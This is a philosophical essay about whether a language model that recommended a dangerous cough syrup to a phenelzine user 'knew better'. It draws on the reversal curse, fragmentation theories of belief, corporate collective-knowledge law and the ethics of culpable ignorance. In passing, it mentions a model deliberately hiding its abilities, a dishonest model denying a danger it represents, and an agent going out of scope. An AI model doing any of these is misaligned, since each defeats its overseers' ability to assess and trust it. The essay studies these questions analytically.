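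The calculation doesn't show that the model's aims were good. A model that gave the danger a probability of 99% during the task, but didn't care about the woman, might have recommended the same syrup. An investigator can predict behaviour from an access table only by also considering what the agent wants. The recommendation alone therefore isn't enough to fill in the bottom row, because inferring from the bad advice that the danger was unavailable assumes the good aims that are in dispute. The entry has to come from other evidence, such as a chain of thought or an internal representation of the danger.

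Questions asked afterwards can also make an agent look more ignorant than it was. Competent cyclists typically start a right turn by steering left, but Elga and Rayo note that most would describe the opposite if asked to explain how to turn. Anyone who only interviewed cyclists would conclude that they lacked information they use every day. Likewise, a model that fails a question about the two drugs asked on its own might have had the answer available when it was giving advice.

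An agent sometimes uses two rows at once. Egan adapts an example from Stalnaker about a student who plays expert chess while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice on their games. A row therefore has to specify what the agent is doing as well as where it is. An AI agent could presumably use information about the interaction when writing a safety leaflet but not when filling in a shopping order, even if both jobs are part of the same task.

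### The reversal curse

The reversal curse, in which a model learns that A is B but not that B is A, closely resembles Jack's problem. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues trained models on statements about fictitious celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. Some celebrities always appeared with the name first, and others always with the description first. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when the prompt gave the second half of a statement, the models were no more likely to continue with the first half than with random words.

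*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the shorthand "A is B" can mislead, because reversing a statement doesn't always produce one that follows from it. For example, phenelzine is an MAO inhibitor, but so are other drugs, so a model that is prompted with "MAO inhibitor" and doesn't answer "phenelzine" has made no mistake. The rule about dextromethorphan, by contrast, can be validly reversed. If people on MAO inhibitors must not take dextromethorphan, then dextromethorphan is unsuitable for people on MAO inhibitors, and a model asked for a cough remedy needs the fact in that direction.

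The reversal curse comes mainly from the order of the words in training. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested another possible explanation, that models don't understand inverse relations such as "husband of" and "wife of", and found that they do. Training on both orders largely removed the failures. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues had already tried a similar remedy in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024). They trained a model on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. They argue that more data alone won't solve the problem, because many facts are too rare even in trillions of tokens.

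Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* that even a single-layer transformer can overcome the curse with suitable training data. Some researchers had taken the curse for a fundamental limit of models that produce text from left to right. In the paper's experiment, a one-billion-parameter model answered 50% of reversed questions correctly after fine-tuning on such data, compared with almost none after fine-tuning on the forward facts alone.

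Frontier models seem more like Jack than Berglund and colleagues' models were. Jack has the name somewhere in his memory and may recall it in the shower, whereas those models gave no sign of having the reversed fact at all. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of 13 models, distinguishes facts that a model has failed to store from facts that it has stored but can't recall directly. Frontier models had stored nearly all the facts in the test, and most of the room for improvement was in recall. Letting the models think before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and reversed questions were among those that benefited most. Perhaps thinking lets a model propose several names and check each one in the direction it learned, as Jack might by running through his neighbours. Whatever the explanation, a model's access to a fact can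 vary between situations even when it doesn't have to combine that fact with others.

### How far answers carry over

The reversal curse concerns the direction of a question, but the text around the question can matter just as much. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) describes a test on 995 questions that a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Adding interfering context cut its accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. The context was designed to cause errors, so an ordinary conversation about packing would probably reduce accuracy less. The result still weakens the argument of the investigator in the phenelzine case, who relied on the model getting both facts right every time, because consistently correct answers in one situation may be poor evidence about another.

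*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) suggests a way to compare two rows directly. It measures a model's stated beliefs and, separately, its behavior when it can choose among several actions, then repeats both measurements after the model has read or discussed a large amount of other material. In the phenelzine case, this would mean comparing the model's answers about the two drugs and its choice of remedy in a fresh conversation with those in the middle of the packing.

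Some evidence counts against fragmentation. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that, for highly capable models facing decision problems, attributing beliefs to a model helps to predict what it will do in new circumstances. The probabilities that these models state when asked are also fairly good measures of their beliefs. These results would be very surprising if the rows of an access table had little to do with one another. Decision problems are, as the paper acknowledges, a very limited part of what people use language models for. Still, the results give the investigator a reason to presume that a frontier model's answers carry over to its choices, at least when the situations are similar.

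### How finely to divide situations

An access table that could explain any behaviour would be useless. Several philosophers have objected that if a theorist may divide situations as finely as they like, the table becomes a list of everything the agent does, with matching information beside each entry. A defender of the model could then excuse any failure. For example, they could add a row for "advising a woman with a dry cough about her holiday packing", enter "no information about drug interactions", and conclude that the model was not to blame.

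Elga and Rayo reply that the situations must be fine enough to account for as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, but still coarse enough for the table to describe that behaviour systematically. This standard is reasonable but vague. Egan says that how to constrain the rows is an open and urgent question, and insists that there must be some pattern of behaviour that would rule out an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires. Other philosophers want the rows to match the actual structure of the agent's mind.

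I think the objection has a practical answer for language models. Researchers already know that what a model can retrieve depends partly on whether it can write out its reasoning, whether the prompt names the bridge entity, and whether the facts are in the prompt or in memory. An investigator can define the rows by such features before looking at the failure, and can then use them to make predictions about other cases. If the model overlooked the danger because it was in the middle of a long task, it should overlook similar facts in similar tasks, including facts it had no motive to ignore.

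### Omniscience inside a fragment

Another objection is that the original problem recurs inside each fragment. Bjerring and Tang (2023) make this objection in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, accepting for the sake of argument that minds have fragments. Suppose a fragment contains two sentences, S₁ and S₂, and a rule of logic that takes the agent from these to S₃. The fragment is a set of possible worlds, and S₁, S₂ and the rule hold in all of them, so S₃ does too. The agent therefore knows S₃ in that fragment. The same reasoning applies to whatever follows from S₂ and S₃, and so on through a proof of any length.

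A defender could say that fragments are so small that none contains both two premises and the rule for combining them. Bjerring and Tang find this psychologically unrealistic, and say that such an agent might fail to draw even trivial conclusions, which would make it hard to call the agent rational. Their objection is fair for people but less convincing for language models, because a model that can state two facts but can't immediately combine them is almost exactly the kind of agent they consider too fragmented to take seriously.

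Elga and Rayo's different defence is to require an agent to respect only the obvious connections between sentences that it is attending to. It may be attending to S₁, S₂ and S₃ but not to S₄. Bjerring and Tang reply with a case in which S₃ is "S₁ and S₂" and S₄ is "S₂ and (S₁ and S₂)". If an agent is attending to all the parts and the rule, it is hard to see why it would not attend to a slightly longer sentence.

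Bjerring and Tang seem right that dividing a mind into fragments can't be the whole explanation. In Detkov and colleagues' network test, the prompt made all the premises available in a single situation, but the conclusion was usually still unavailable.

This counts against treating each row as a set of possible worlds, but an access table doesn't have to be built that way. In their earlier paper, Elga and Rayo allow rows to contain individual propositions without everything that follows from them. That version is less elegant and loses their preferred explanation of why people aren't omniscient, but it suits the phenelzine case better. If a row had to contain all the consequences of its contents, the model's defender would have to show that at least one of the two facts was unavailable when the model gave its advice. If a row can omit some consequences, the model could have had both facts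 available and still have missed the danger.

### Divided storage or limited processing

Onofri (2025), in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, argues that fragments are unnecessary. In an example adapted from one of Stalnaker's, a machine receives two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together they settle whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine's behaviour cannot depend on the sum until an engineer adds a third component that compares the other two. Before then, the machine has the information but lacks a processing step.

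Onofri answers Bjerring and Tang with a machine that tests whether one formula follows from another by applying a rule of logic until it runs out of time. It can confirm that S₁ implies S₂ and that S₂ implies S₃, but it may not have time to confirm that S₁ implies S₃. This can happen even if its beliefs are undivided. Onofri acknowledges that this is a toy machine, and that explaining a real mind this way would require empirical evidence about how that mind processes information.

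Researchers have begun to collect that evidence for language models, and it supports both sides. The failures that Biran and colleagues repaired by back-patching look like limits on processing. Balesni and colleagues' models could combine two invented facts that appeared in the same training document, but not two that appeared in separate documents. That looks more like divided storage, although a model may also need practice in processing facts together.

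The dispute has limited bearing on the charge against the model. Onofri defines access as a disposition to make some behaviour depend on some information in a given condition. Like an access table, this definition includes both the situation and the purpose, so Onofri could fill in the table for the phenelzine case without believing in fragments. Elga and Rayo also state that a table is neutral about the mechanism that produces the pattern of access.

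Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* (2026) criticises fragmentation for a related reason. Schwarz describes making a chess move that lets his opponent force checkmate in two moves. A friend could explain the threat step by step without telling him anything new. He concludes that he had trouble accessing what he already knew, and considers fragmentation a promising account of this problem but a "crude simplification". People can usually combine two or three relevant facts but not seven or eight, and the fragmentation models he knows of don't explain why the number matters.

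Schwarz thinks the general problem is retrieving information in the format a task requires from a store that holds it in many formats. Retrieval may fail because the conversion is too hard or because the store is poorly indexed. Both failures have plausible counterparts in language models. The bridge entity may take one form as an answer and another as the start of a lookup, and the reversal curse resembles an index that works in only one direction. Schwarz also warns that there may be no simple, systematic description of what an agent can access. If so, an investigator can't derive the bottom row of the table from the others and will have to measure it.

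### Knowing in some row

One could still defend step 3 by appealing to Lewis's 1996 suggestion that a person knows something if any one compartment of their mind knows it. The model in the table knows of the danger when it can reason about the two drugs, so on this principle it knew, and step 3 is true.

Elga and Rayo reject the corresponding principle for confidence, that one row of the table is enough. A puzzler who is stuck looking for a word ending in "mt" gives a low probability to "dreamt" being an English word with that spelling, but a high one when she has the word in mind. If one row were enough, she would be confident both that it is such a word and that it isn't. Requiring every row to agree is no better, because she would then not count as confident about a word she uses all the time. Elga and Rayo prefer to attribute a belief when the whole table predicts enough of the behaviour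 that people associate with it.

By that loose standard, it may be good English to say that the model knew the syrup was dangerous, just as Egan's friend knew that computers need electricity. But this reading supports step 3 while undermining step 5. If "knew" means only that the information was available in some situation, then a model can know of the danger, have good aims and still give bad advice, as the calculation with the syrup and the honey showed. The knew-better argument can support a conclusion about the model's aims only if the information about the danger was available in the situation in which the model chose.

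If a model knows something in one situation, that can be evidence that it knows it in another, but it isn't proof. The evidence is better when the two situations are more alike, so an investigator would learn more by returning to the packing conversation than by starting a new one. Even there, asking "Is this syrup safe with phenelzine?" puts the model in a different situation, because the question mentions the two drugs together.

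## How many consequences to attribute: lessons from corporate knowledge

Courts dealt with unmade inferences long before language models existed, because companies also fail to make them. *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis, 2019) gives an example based on a real prosecution. A gas pipeline explodes and kills several people. The gas company's office staff knew the federal safety standards, and its field crews knew how they were running the pipeline, but nobody knew both. American law makes it a crime to violate these standards knowingly, and Diamantis asks whether such a company knew it was violating them.

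Under the traditional rule, respondeat superior, a company knows whatever at least one employee knows in the course of the job. Prosecutors must therefore find a single employee with all the guilty knowledge, and in this case there isn't one. The result is the same whether a technical fault kept the two groups from sharing information or an executive cut the link between departments to limit the company's legal exposure. Diamantis objects that the rule rewards companies for keeping their employees ignorant.

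### The Bank of New England

The best-known attempt to close this loophole is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a decision of the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller at the bank between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000 to the government within 15 days. Bank of New England reported none of McDonough's until May 1985, shortly after receiving a grand jury subpoena.

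The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew at work. If three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the judge said, "the bank knows them all". Lawyers call this the collective knowledge doctrine. The bank objected that the instruction let the jury convict it for "negligently maintaining a poor communications network". The First Circuit upheld the conviction and called the instruction "not only proper but necessary" because the bank, like all large corporations, divided its knowledge into compartments.

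Later accounts often change the facts in ways that make them fit the doctrine better. In *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, Elliott describes the customer using a different teller for each transaction, so that no teller sees the total. Diamantis also describes several tellers cashing the cheques separately. But according to the court's opinion, the customer, McDonough, gave all the cheques for each withdrawal to one teller, who handed him the cash all at once. Two head tellers knew about his withdrawals and about the duty to report them. A former teller testified that one of them had once chosen not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer".

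Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) conclude in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* that the court seems to have relied on this head teller for the bank's intent. If so, the traditional rule would have been enough to convict. Both head tellers were acquitted of aiding the bank's failures to report, which makes this reading a little awkward. The doctrine's most famous case is therefore less like the cough syrup example than like the Hugging Face agent that wrote down that it was going out of scope.

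The First Circuit had decided a closer match two years earlier, in *United States v. Anzalone*. A bank sold a customer nine cheques on nine separate days, each for less than $10,000 and together worth $75,000. The court held that the bank had committed no crime by failing to report the purchases, because it did not know that the customer was splitting them up to avoid the reporting rule.

### Two withdrawals of $5,500

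Diamantis adapts the Bank of New England case so that no employee has the whole picture:

- (A) A teller at one branch knows that a customer withdrew $5,500.
- (B) A teller at another branch knows that a customer, who happens to be the same person, withdrew $5,500.
- (C) A third employee knows that the bank must report cash transactions totalling more than $10,000.

The total is $11,000, so the bank has to file a report. Did it know that?

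As courts state it, the doctrine adds up the employees' knowledge. This gives K(A), K(B) and K(C), where K now means "the bank knows that". It doesn't give K(the bank must report), because none of the three employees knew the bank had to report. Someone still had to add the two sums and compare the total with the limit. This version of the doctrine would not lead to a conviction in a case like this one, and Diamantis calls it "entirely toothless" in a shorter piece, *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*.

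(The example also depends on the tellers having noted the customer's name. If each knew only that somebody had withdrawn $5,500, the duty to report would not follow from what they knew. The customer is the bridge entity here, as the class of MAO inhibitors is in the phenelzine case.)

Courts that apply the doctrine go further, often without saying so. They add up what the employees knew and then treat the company as also knowing whatever follows from it. The trial judge in the Bank of New England case did both in one instruction, telling the jury that the bank knew of the reporting requirement if the sum of what its employees knew "amounted to" such knowledge. If nothing limits the inferences, the company's knowledge is closed under entailment, which makes the company logically omniscient. Diamantis points out that a court would then be treating an oversight as knowledge.

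### Cost and common practice

Diamantis wants courts to attribute to a corporation only the inferences that are close enough to what its employees know. Counting logical steps would be a poor measure of closeness, because the same step is harder for some reasoners than for others. An adult can add 2 and 3 immediately, but a six-year-old may have to count on their fingers. Diamantis therefore measures closeness with two variables.

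One is effort, which for a company means the cost of designing, installing and running a system that would have gathered the scattered facts and put some employee in a position to know the conclusion. The other is obviousness, which is the share of comparable companies that have such a system. Companies are comparable if they are similar in size, industry and perhaps complexity.

If a program to total each customer's cash withdrawals across all branches is cheap, and nearly every bank of this size runs one, then the bank knew that it had to report the two withdrawals, although none of its employees did. If the program would be prohibitively expensive and hardly any bank has one, then the bank had the information but did not know that it had to report them.

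Diamantis makes the test strict so that it remains a test of knowledge. A conclusion counts as known only if inferring it takes relatively little effort and a "significant supermajority" of comparable companies could have done so. A test of reasonable behaviour might instead cover whatever most companies would have worked out with modest effort. Diamantis gives no figure for the effort or the supermajority and leaves the cut-off to policymakers and courts.

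One of the two arguments for the proposal is about deterrence. An extra dollar spent on compliance is worthwhile only if it prevents more than a dollar's worth of crime. Companies have a reason to spend too little under respondeat superior, and too much if every inference is attributed to them. Under Diamantis's test, a company would count as knowing more as compliance software became cheaper, which would encourage it to buy the software.

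The argument from desert is that jurors already judge individual experts in this way. If a doctor denies realising that redness and swelling meant an advanced infection, other doctors can testify about how easy that inference was and whether most doctors would have made it. The denial becomes less believable the easier and more common the inference is. This testimony is evidence about what the defendant actually knew, whereas deterrence can justify treating a company as if it knew something it did not. The testimony is therefore closer to what the investigator in the phenelzine case needs.

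Diamantis concedes that the test would cost more to apply than the existing rules. Courts would have to hear expert witnesses on compliance systems, and companies would find it harder to predict what a court would say they knew.

### Negligence punished as knowledge

Commentators disagree about how widely courts have accepted collective knowledge. Elliott writes that most federal circuits have adopted the doctrine but rarely apply it. Diamantis, writing in 2019, found only one court that had unambiguously endorsed it since its introduction. Part of the explanation may be that, according to Nyquist and colleagues, some courts are willing to add up what employees know but become sceptical when the total is used to prove a guilty state of mind.

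In 1990, for example, a federal court in Pennsylvania accepted that employees' knowledge could be added together but said that specific intent could not. In 2010 another court rejected collective knowledge in a civil case about false claims for government money. It objected to piecing together scraps of "innocent" knowledge held by officials who might never have been in contact. In the case behind Diamantis's pipeline example, prosecutors told the grand jury that it could charge Pacific Gas and Electric on the basis of all its employees' actions. But at trial in 2016, the judge told the jury that the company had acted willfully only if a particular employee had.

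The US Department of Justice has also become less keen on theories of collective knowledge. In 2025 the head of its Criminal Division said that foreign bribery enforcement should focus on individual misconduct, not "collective knowledge theories". That December, he and the deputy attorney general said that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they also have enough evidence to charge an individual.

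Much of this reluctance comes from the complaint that the Bank of New England made on appeal. The law usually punishes knowing wrongdoing more severely than negligence. A company whose departments don't talk to each other may well be negligent, but under the collective knowledge doctrine a court can convict it of a crime that requires knowledge. In Elliott's example, an employee of a tax preparer unknowingly submits a return with false information on a day when a colleague who knew it was false is off sick. On the broadest reading of the doctrine, the firm knowingly filed a false return.

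The courts' distinction between knowledge and intent also matters to the knew-better argument, because it separates step 3 from step 5. Under a generous rule for attributing knowledge, a company or a model may count as having "known" of a danger that nobody had worked out. But it would be a mistake to infer bad intent from that kind of knowledge. We usually infer bad intent because someone saw the danger and went ahead, and here nobody saw it.

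### A score for companies that use AI

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to replace such judgements with a measurement. Perrier argues that a company that can search all its documents in seconds has a weaker claim to ignorance than one that would need archivists to work for months. Each way in which a company could establish a fact receives a score:

score = (1 − ε) ÷ (1 + t/τ)

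Here ε is the method's error rate, t is the time it takes and τ is a reference time that depends on the context. The company's score for the fact is the score of its best available method. If a company has used a method that scores above a chosen threshold, it has actual knowledge of the result. If it could have used such a method but didn't, it has constructive knowledge, the legal term for what a party ought to have known.

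Perrier illustrates the idea with a toy simulation of two companies and 62 invented documents, some of which use euphemisms such as "market harmony" for price fixing. One company searches by keyword, while the other searches by meaning and has a language model check the results. The second company's system answered all four test questions correctly in about two seconds each and scored 0.83, above the threshold of 0.7. The keyword search missed relevant documents on two questions and scored zero on both.

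On the other two questions the keyword search made no errors, but it took about six seconds and scored 0.63 and 0.62. So the company did not count as knowing something it had just looked up correctly. The scores imply a reference time of about ten seconds, so even a perfect search has to finish in about 4.3 seconds to pass. With a reference time of 20 seconds, the same searches would have scored about 0.77 and passed. The formula helps set out what a verdict depends on, but someone still has to choose τ and the threshold. Perrier leaves the question of how to ground the thresholds to future research.

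### Four standards for a model

We also have to decide where to stop attributing consequences to a model. There are at least four natural stopping points, and at each one we attribute more to the model than at the one before.

*Explicit knowledge* consists of the consequences that the model stated or internally represented when it acted. *Available knowledge* adds the consequences it would have given if asked in the same context, with the same room to reason. *Recoverable knowledge* adds the consequences it reaches only with more reasoning, a better prompt or light further training. *Implicit knowledge*, as before, is everything that follows logically from what the model knows.

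The table applies these standards to four versions of the phenelzine case. In each, the model recommends the syrup and later answers both of the investigator's questions correctly.

| What else the investigator finds | Explicit | Available | Recoverable | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrote that the syrup was dangerous for her, then recommended it | Knew | Knew | Knew | Knew |
| It had not considered the danger, but would have named it if asked at that moment | Did not know | Knew | Knew | Knew |
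| It names the danger only when it has more room to reason than it had then | Did not know | Did not know | Knew | Knew |
| It cannot connect the two facts even with reasoning, better prompts and light training | Did not know | Did not know | Did not know | Knew |

The knew-better argument as it stands uses the last column, because it goes directly from the two facts to their consequence. The implicit standard is simple to apply, since an investigator only has to confirm the premises and check the logic. It might also be a good rule for making developers pay for harm, if the aim were to make them as careful as possible. But it gives the same verdict in all four rows, including the one in which even a model with the best intentions could not have saved the woman, so the verdict is no evidence about the model's aims.

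The explicit standard is at the other extreme and resembles respondeat superior. An investigator has to find all the guilty knowledge in one place, such as a sentence in the chain of thought or a representation of the danger in the network, which is the best evidence one could hope for.

It has the weakness that Diamantis finds in respondeat superior. If only written conclusions counted, a developer could make its models look innocent by training them to write less. Counting internal representations as well helps, but current techniques for reading them miss much of what they contain, so many models that knew of a danger would be judged not to have known.

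The available standard avoids some of these problems. It concerns the situation in which the model chose the syrup, and an investigator can apply it without inspecting the network's internals, by restoring the conversation and asking the model a question. "Is there any reason why she shouldn't take this?" is a much better question than one that mentions phenelzine or MAO inhibitors, because the model has to find both premises itself.

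Even the better question tells the model that there may be something to look for. A model can have the danger available and never consider it, much as Aristotle's man could have worked out that the mule was not pregnant. What the available standard establishes is that the model had the ability and the room to see the danger, which removes one excuse. It doesn't show that the model saw it. (A dishonest model creates the opposite problem, since it might represent the danger and deny it when asked. That is why the available standard has to include explicit knowledge as well.)

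The best argument for the recoverable standard is that outputs can badly understate a model's abilities, as Codex's did when it was shown buggy examples. A model that hid an ability on purpose would also look incompetent until someone found a way to bring it out. So anyone measuring a model's abilities should try better prompts and some extra training.

We can't reliably infer what a model knew from what it could learn or work out under better conditions. Diamantis quotes the legal scholar Warren Seavey, who warned in 1927 that if people counted as knowing everything they could have learned with reasonable effort, someone too lazy to finish training as a doctor would be held to a doctor's knowledge for life.

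### The Codex clause as a recoverable standard

Chen and colleagues use the recoverable standard when they define intent misalignment for Codex. They count a model as "capable" of any answer it would give with a better prompt, such as an instruction to reason step by step.

GPT-4o's results on the SOCRATES questions show how many failures this covers. Out of 100 questions for which it knew both facts, it would fail about 92 when it had to answer immediately, and a chain of thought would correct about 85 of those 92.

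The 85 meet both conditions. The user would prefer the right answer, which the model is capable of giving in the latent sense, and the model can recognize that someone who asks a factual question wants a true answer. More than nine tenths of GPT-4o's failures therefore count as intent misalignment. But the experimenters had ruled out the reasoning, so it would be very odd to conclude that the model failed to say who hosted the Olympics because its intent was misaligned.

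To fix this, the conditions could require that the model be able to produce the better output, and to recognise that the user wants it, in the same context and with the same room to reason. That would replace the recoverable standard with the available one. The 85 failures would then count as incompetence in that setting, and the syrup would count as intent misalignment only if the model could have recognised the danger when it gave its advice. But the change would also excuse Codex for some of the buggy code that Chen and colleagues wanted the conditions to catch. If a model can write good code only after good examples, good code is not available to it after bad ones. The amended conditions would also still classify a well-meaning model as intent-misaligned if it could have recognised the danger but did not think to check for it.

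### Reasoning cost and comparable models

We can use Diamantis's two variables to distinguish the wide range of cases between available and recoverable knowledge. For a model, the natural measure of effort is how much reasoning it needs to reliably reach the conclusion from the same context. A model that needs only to write "phenelzine is an MAO inhibitor" was much closer to recognizing the danger than one that needs 2,000 tokens and a hint.

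How hard an inference is to make also depends on who controls the resources it requires. A bank that lacks a program for adding up withdrawals can buy one, but a model whose developer has switched off its reasoning can't write even one short sentence to itself, however little that would have cost the developer. An investigator should therefore count only reasoning that the model could have done at the time. Reasoning it couldn't have done is relevant to whether the developer should have allowed more.

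For models, the counterpart of obviousness is the share of comparable models that draw the inference in the same context with the same room to reason, but this part of the test carries over less well. Of the three models that Yu and colleagues compared, one failed to put known dates in order nearly half the time, while the other two seldom or never failed. If those two are its peers, the inference was fairly obvious, and a court applying Diamantis's test might lean towards saying that the weakest model knew the order. But that model's high failure rate is good evidence that it often didn't make the inference, even though the others could.

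The verdict also depends on which models the model is compared with. The answer to the three-step riddle about Belgrade's airport is obvious by the standard of GPT-6 Astra but far from obvious by the standard of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same company. Because new models improve quickly, an investigator would at least have to compare a model with others from the same period.

Peer performance is more useful as evidence, as doctors' testimony is about another doctor. If nearly all similar models warn the woman about the syrup in the same conversation, we should doubt the claim that this one couldn't infer the danger. We should doubt it less if the model also misses inferences of the same kind when nothing is at stake.

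### Where a model differs from a firm

The most important difference is the purpose of the attribution. A court that says a bank knew its customer's total may be using a fiction, which can still be good policy if it leads banks to install better software. Step 3 of the knew-better argument, however, has to be true, because if an investigator attributes knowledge to a model that didn't have it, the developer may retrain the model's aims when the fault was in its reasoning.

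Companies also have some control over how information moves inside them, since managers decide which departments talk to each other and can change this when something goes wrong. A model has no control over how many layers it has or whether it may write out its reasoning. If its internal "communications network" is poor, the complaint should be against the people who designed and deployed it.

Elliott's proposal for companies fits this situation well. Elliott would ask whether the managers had built a regulatory system complex enough to take in the information the law required, rather than look for a corporate mind. In the phenelzine case, the equivalent question is whether the developer should have given the model more room to reason or checked its advice against a database of drug interactions. We can answer that without settling what the model knew.

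The Bank of New England also had more time than a model that answers without reasoning. It had 15 days to report each withdrawal, and its staff could have asked one another about McDonough on any of those days. The model has only its forward passes, and if it identifies the drug class too late in one of them to use it, it has no comparable chance to put the facts together.

The comparison with firms is much closer for a team of AI agents. One agent might read the woman's medical record while another orders her cough remedy, with neither able to see the other's context. Even if both were excellent at combining facts, the team would still buy the syrup unless one messaged the other. An investigator who pooled their logs would find both premises, just as a prosecutor could find both withdrawals in the bank's records, but would still have to show that some agent had combined them.

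## When failing to think it through is itself a fault

If the model never connected phenelzine with dextromethorphan, it did not know that the syrup was dangerous, and step 3 of the knew-better argument is false. It might still be at fault. A driver who hits a cyclist after failing to look in the mirror can truthfully say "I never saw him", but few people would accept that as an excuse.

Aristotle discusses a related problem in Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he asks how people can do what they know they shouldn't. Part of his answer is that someone may have knowledge without using it. He thinks it would be extraordinary for someone to act badly while using the knowledge that the act is bad, but not while merely having it. A man may know that dry food is good for all humans, that he is human and that a certain kind of food is dry, but not use the knowledge that the food in front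 of him is that kind.

The same distinction explains the mistake about the mule, but Aristotle adds a cause, appetite, in his example of sweet things. Someone believes that he ought not to taste sweet things, and also that they are pleasant. When he wants the sweet thing in front of him, appetite leads him to it and he does not act on the prohibition. Aristotle compares his condition to being asleep, mad or drunk. People in such a condition can still say the right words, as when a drunk recites the verses of the philosopher Empedocles. Beginners can likewise string together the phrases of a subject they do not yet understand. On this view, the model's correct answers to the investigator do not show what knowledge it was using when it chose the syrup, and it might have been merely reciting even a correct sentence in its chain of thought.

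Before we treat unused knowledge as an excuse or a fault, we need to find out why it went unused. In Book 3 Aristotle observes that lawmakers punish people for ignorance they brought on themselves. They double the penalty for drunk offenders, who could have stayed sober, and they punish ignorance that comes from carelessness. He considers the objection that some people are simply careless, and replies that they made themselves that way by living loosely.

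### Tracing ignorance to an earlier fault

Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, describes a walker, Ed, who strays onto private land without realising it. If the boundary was well marked and Ed negligently missed the signs, he is to blame for trespassing. If he watched for signs and missed them anyway, he is not to blame, even though he could have looked up the boundary at the municipal office beforehand. Morality requires ordinary prudence of him, which is much less than doing everything in his power.

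Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman have built a much more radical argument on cases like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets it out at length. Its main premises are roughly these:

- Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for it only if they are to blame for the ignorance.
- People can't choose their beliefs at will, so they are to blame for their ignorance only if it came from something they did or neglected earlier, and they are to blame for that.
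- Nobody is directly to blame for an act unless they knew at the time that it was wrong.

Suppose a doctor gives a patient the wrong medicine because she doesn't know its side effects. She is to blame only if she is to blame for not knowing, perhaps because she skipped a training course. But if she didn't realise she ought to attend, she is to blame for skipping it only if an earlier fault explains why she didn't realise, and so on. This chain of faults can end only at something she did knowing it was wrong. Few careless people have ever knowingly decided to be careless, so most ordinary blame for carelessness would be a mistake.

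This argument would clear the model of blame in almost every case, because a model has hardly any past in which it could have committed the earlier fault, apart from its training and the conversation so far.

The best objection comes from FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*. He supposes that Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, sincerely believes his methods are acceptable. Potter never knowingly neglected his moral education, but he dismissed every criticism as naive, out of arrogance and laziness. FitzPatrick thinks he is plainly to blame, because blame depends on what we could reasonably have expected of him. In business, Potter would never have trusted a single group of analysts with an interest in the answer, and he only had to apply the same standard to his moral opinions.

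Neil Levy replies that Potter does not see his arrogance as a vice, so by his own standards he has no reason to correct it, and we can't reasonably expect him to. This reply has some force where someone's whole outlook is mistaken but is much weaker in the phenelzine case. A model that readily says people should check for drug interactions already has, by its own standards, a reason to check for one.

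### Forgetting without ill will

George Sher's *Who Knew?* (2009) argues directly against the third premise. In one of his cases, Alessandra leaves the family's dog in the van on a hot day while she collects her children from school. The pick-up has never taken long, but this time a dispute about misbehaviour and punishment keeps her there for hours. She forgets the dog and later finds it unconscious.

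Sher holds that Alessandra is to blame for what happened to the dog, although she did not realise that she was neglecting it, bore it no ill will and had done nothing wrong earlier. He concludes that blame does not require awareness, ill will or earlier wrongdoing. In his view, people are responsible for a wrong they were unaware of if they had evidence that it was wrong, their failure to recognise this fell below some applicable standard, and the failure came from the attitudes, dispositions and traits that make them who they are. Those traits include how quickly and accurately a person draws inferences, so failing to draw one could easily be a failure of this kind.

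Critics answer that a cause inside Alessandra isn't enough, because her forgetting shows nothing about how much she cares. Levy also doubts that she could have remembered. If she would rarely remember the dog in similar situations, it seems wrong to say she had the capacity to, and if a single imaginable situation in which she remembers were enough, far too many people would be to blame. Levy suspects that our intuition about the case is mistaken, since people tend to infer a lack of concern from a bad outcome. Experiments described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggest otherwise, because people judging such cases seem to care mainly about whether the forgetful person had an adequate opportunity to remember.

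Even if Sher is right, his argument does not support step 5, because Alessandra is at fault although nothing is wrong with her aims. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Who Knew?* raises a similar worry about the word "responsible". In another of Sher's cases, a ferry pilot runs onto charted rocks while daydreaming. When we ask whether he is responsible, we might be asking whether he should lose his licence, or whether his friends should think less of him. A developer could likewise decide that a model which misses drug interactions shouldn't give medical advice, without concluding that it is indifferent to patients.

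We need a narrower principle to reach a conclusion about aims. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, uses "attributionism" for the view that people are culpable for their ignorance whenever it is due to a lack of moral concern. For example, someone may forget a friend's birthday because the friend doesn't matter much to them. On this view, the missed inference about the syrup counts against the model's aims only if the model missed it because it didn't care.

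### Wilful blindness

Sometimes people arrange their own ignorance. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), which FindLaw reproduces, the US Supreme Court considered a deep fryer whose outer surface stayed cool, for which the French company SEB held the American patent. Pentalpha, a manufacturer in Hong Kong, bought an SEB fryer there, which had no American patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him it was a copy. The lawyer did not find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha started selling fryers to an American company.

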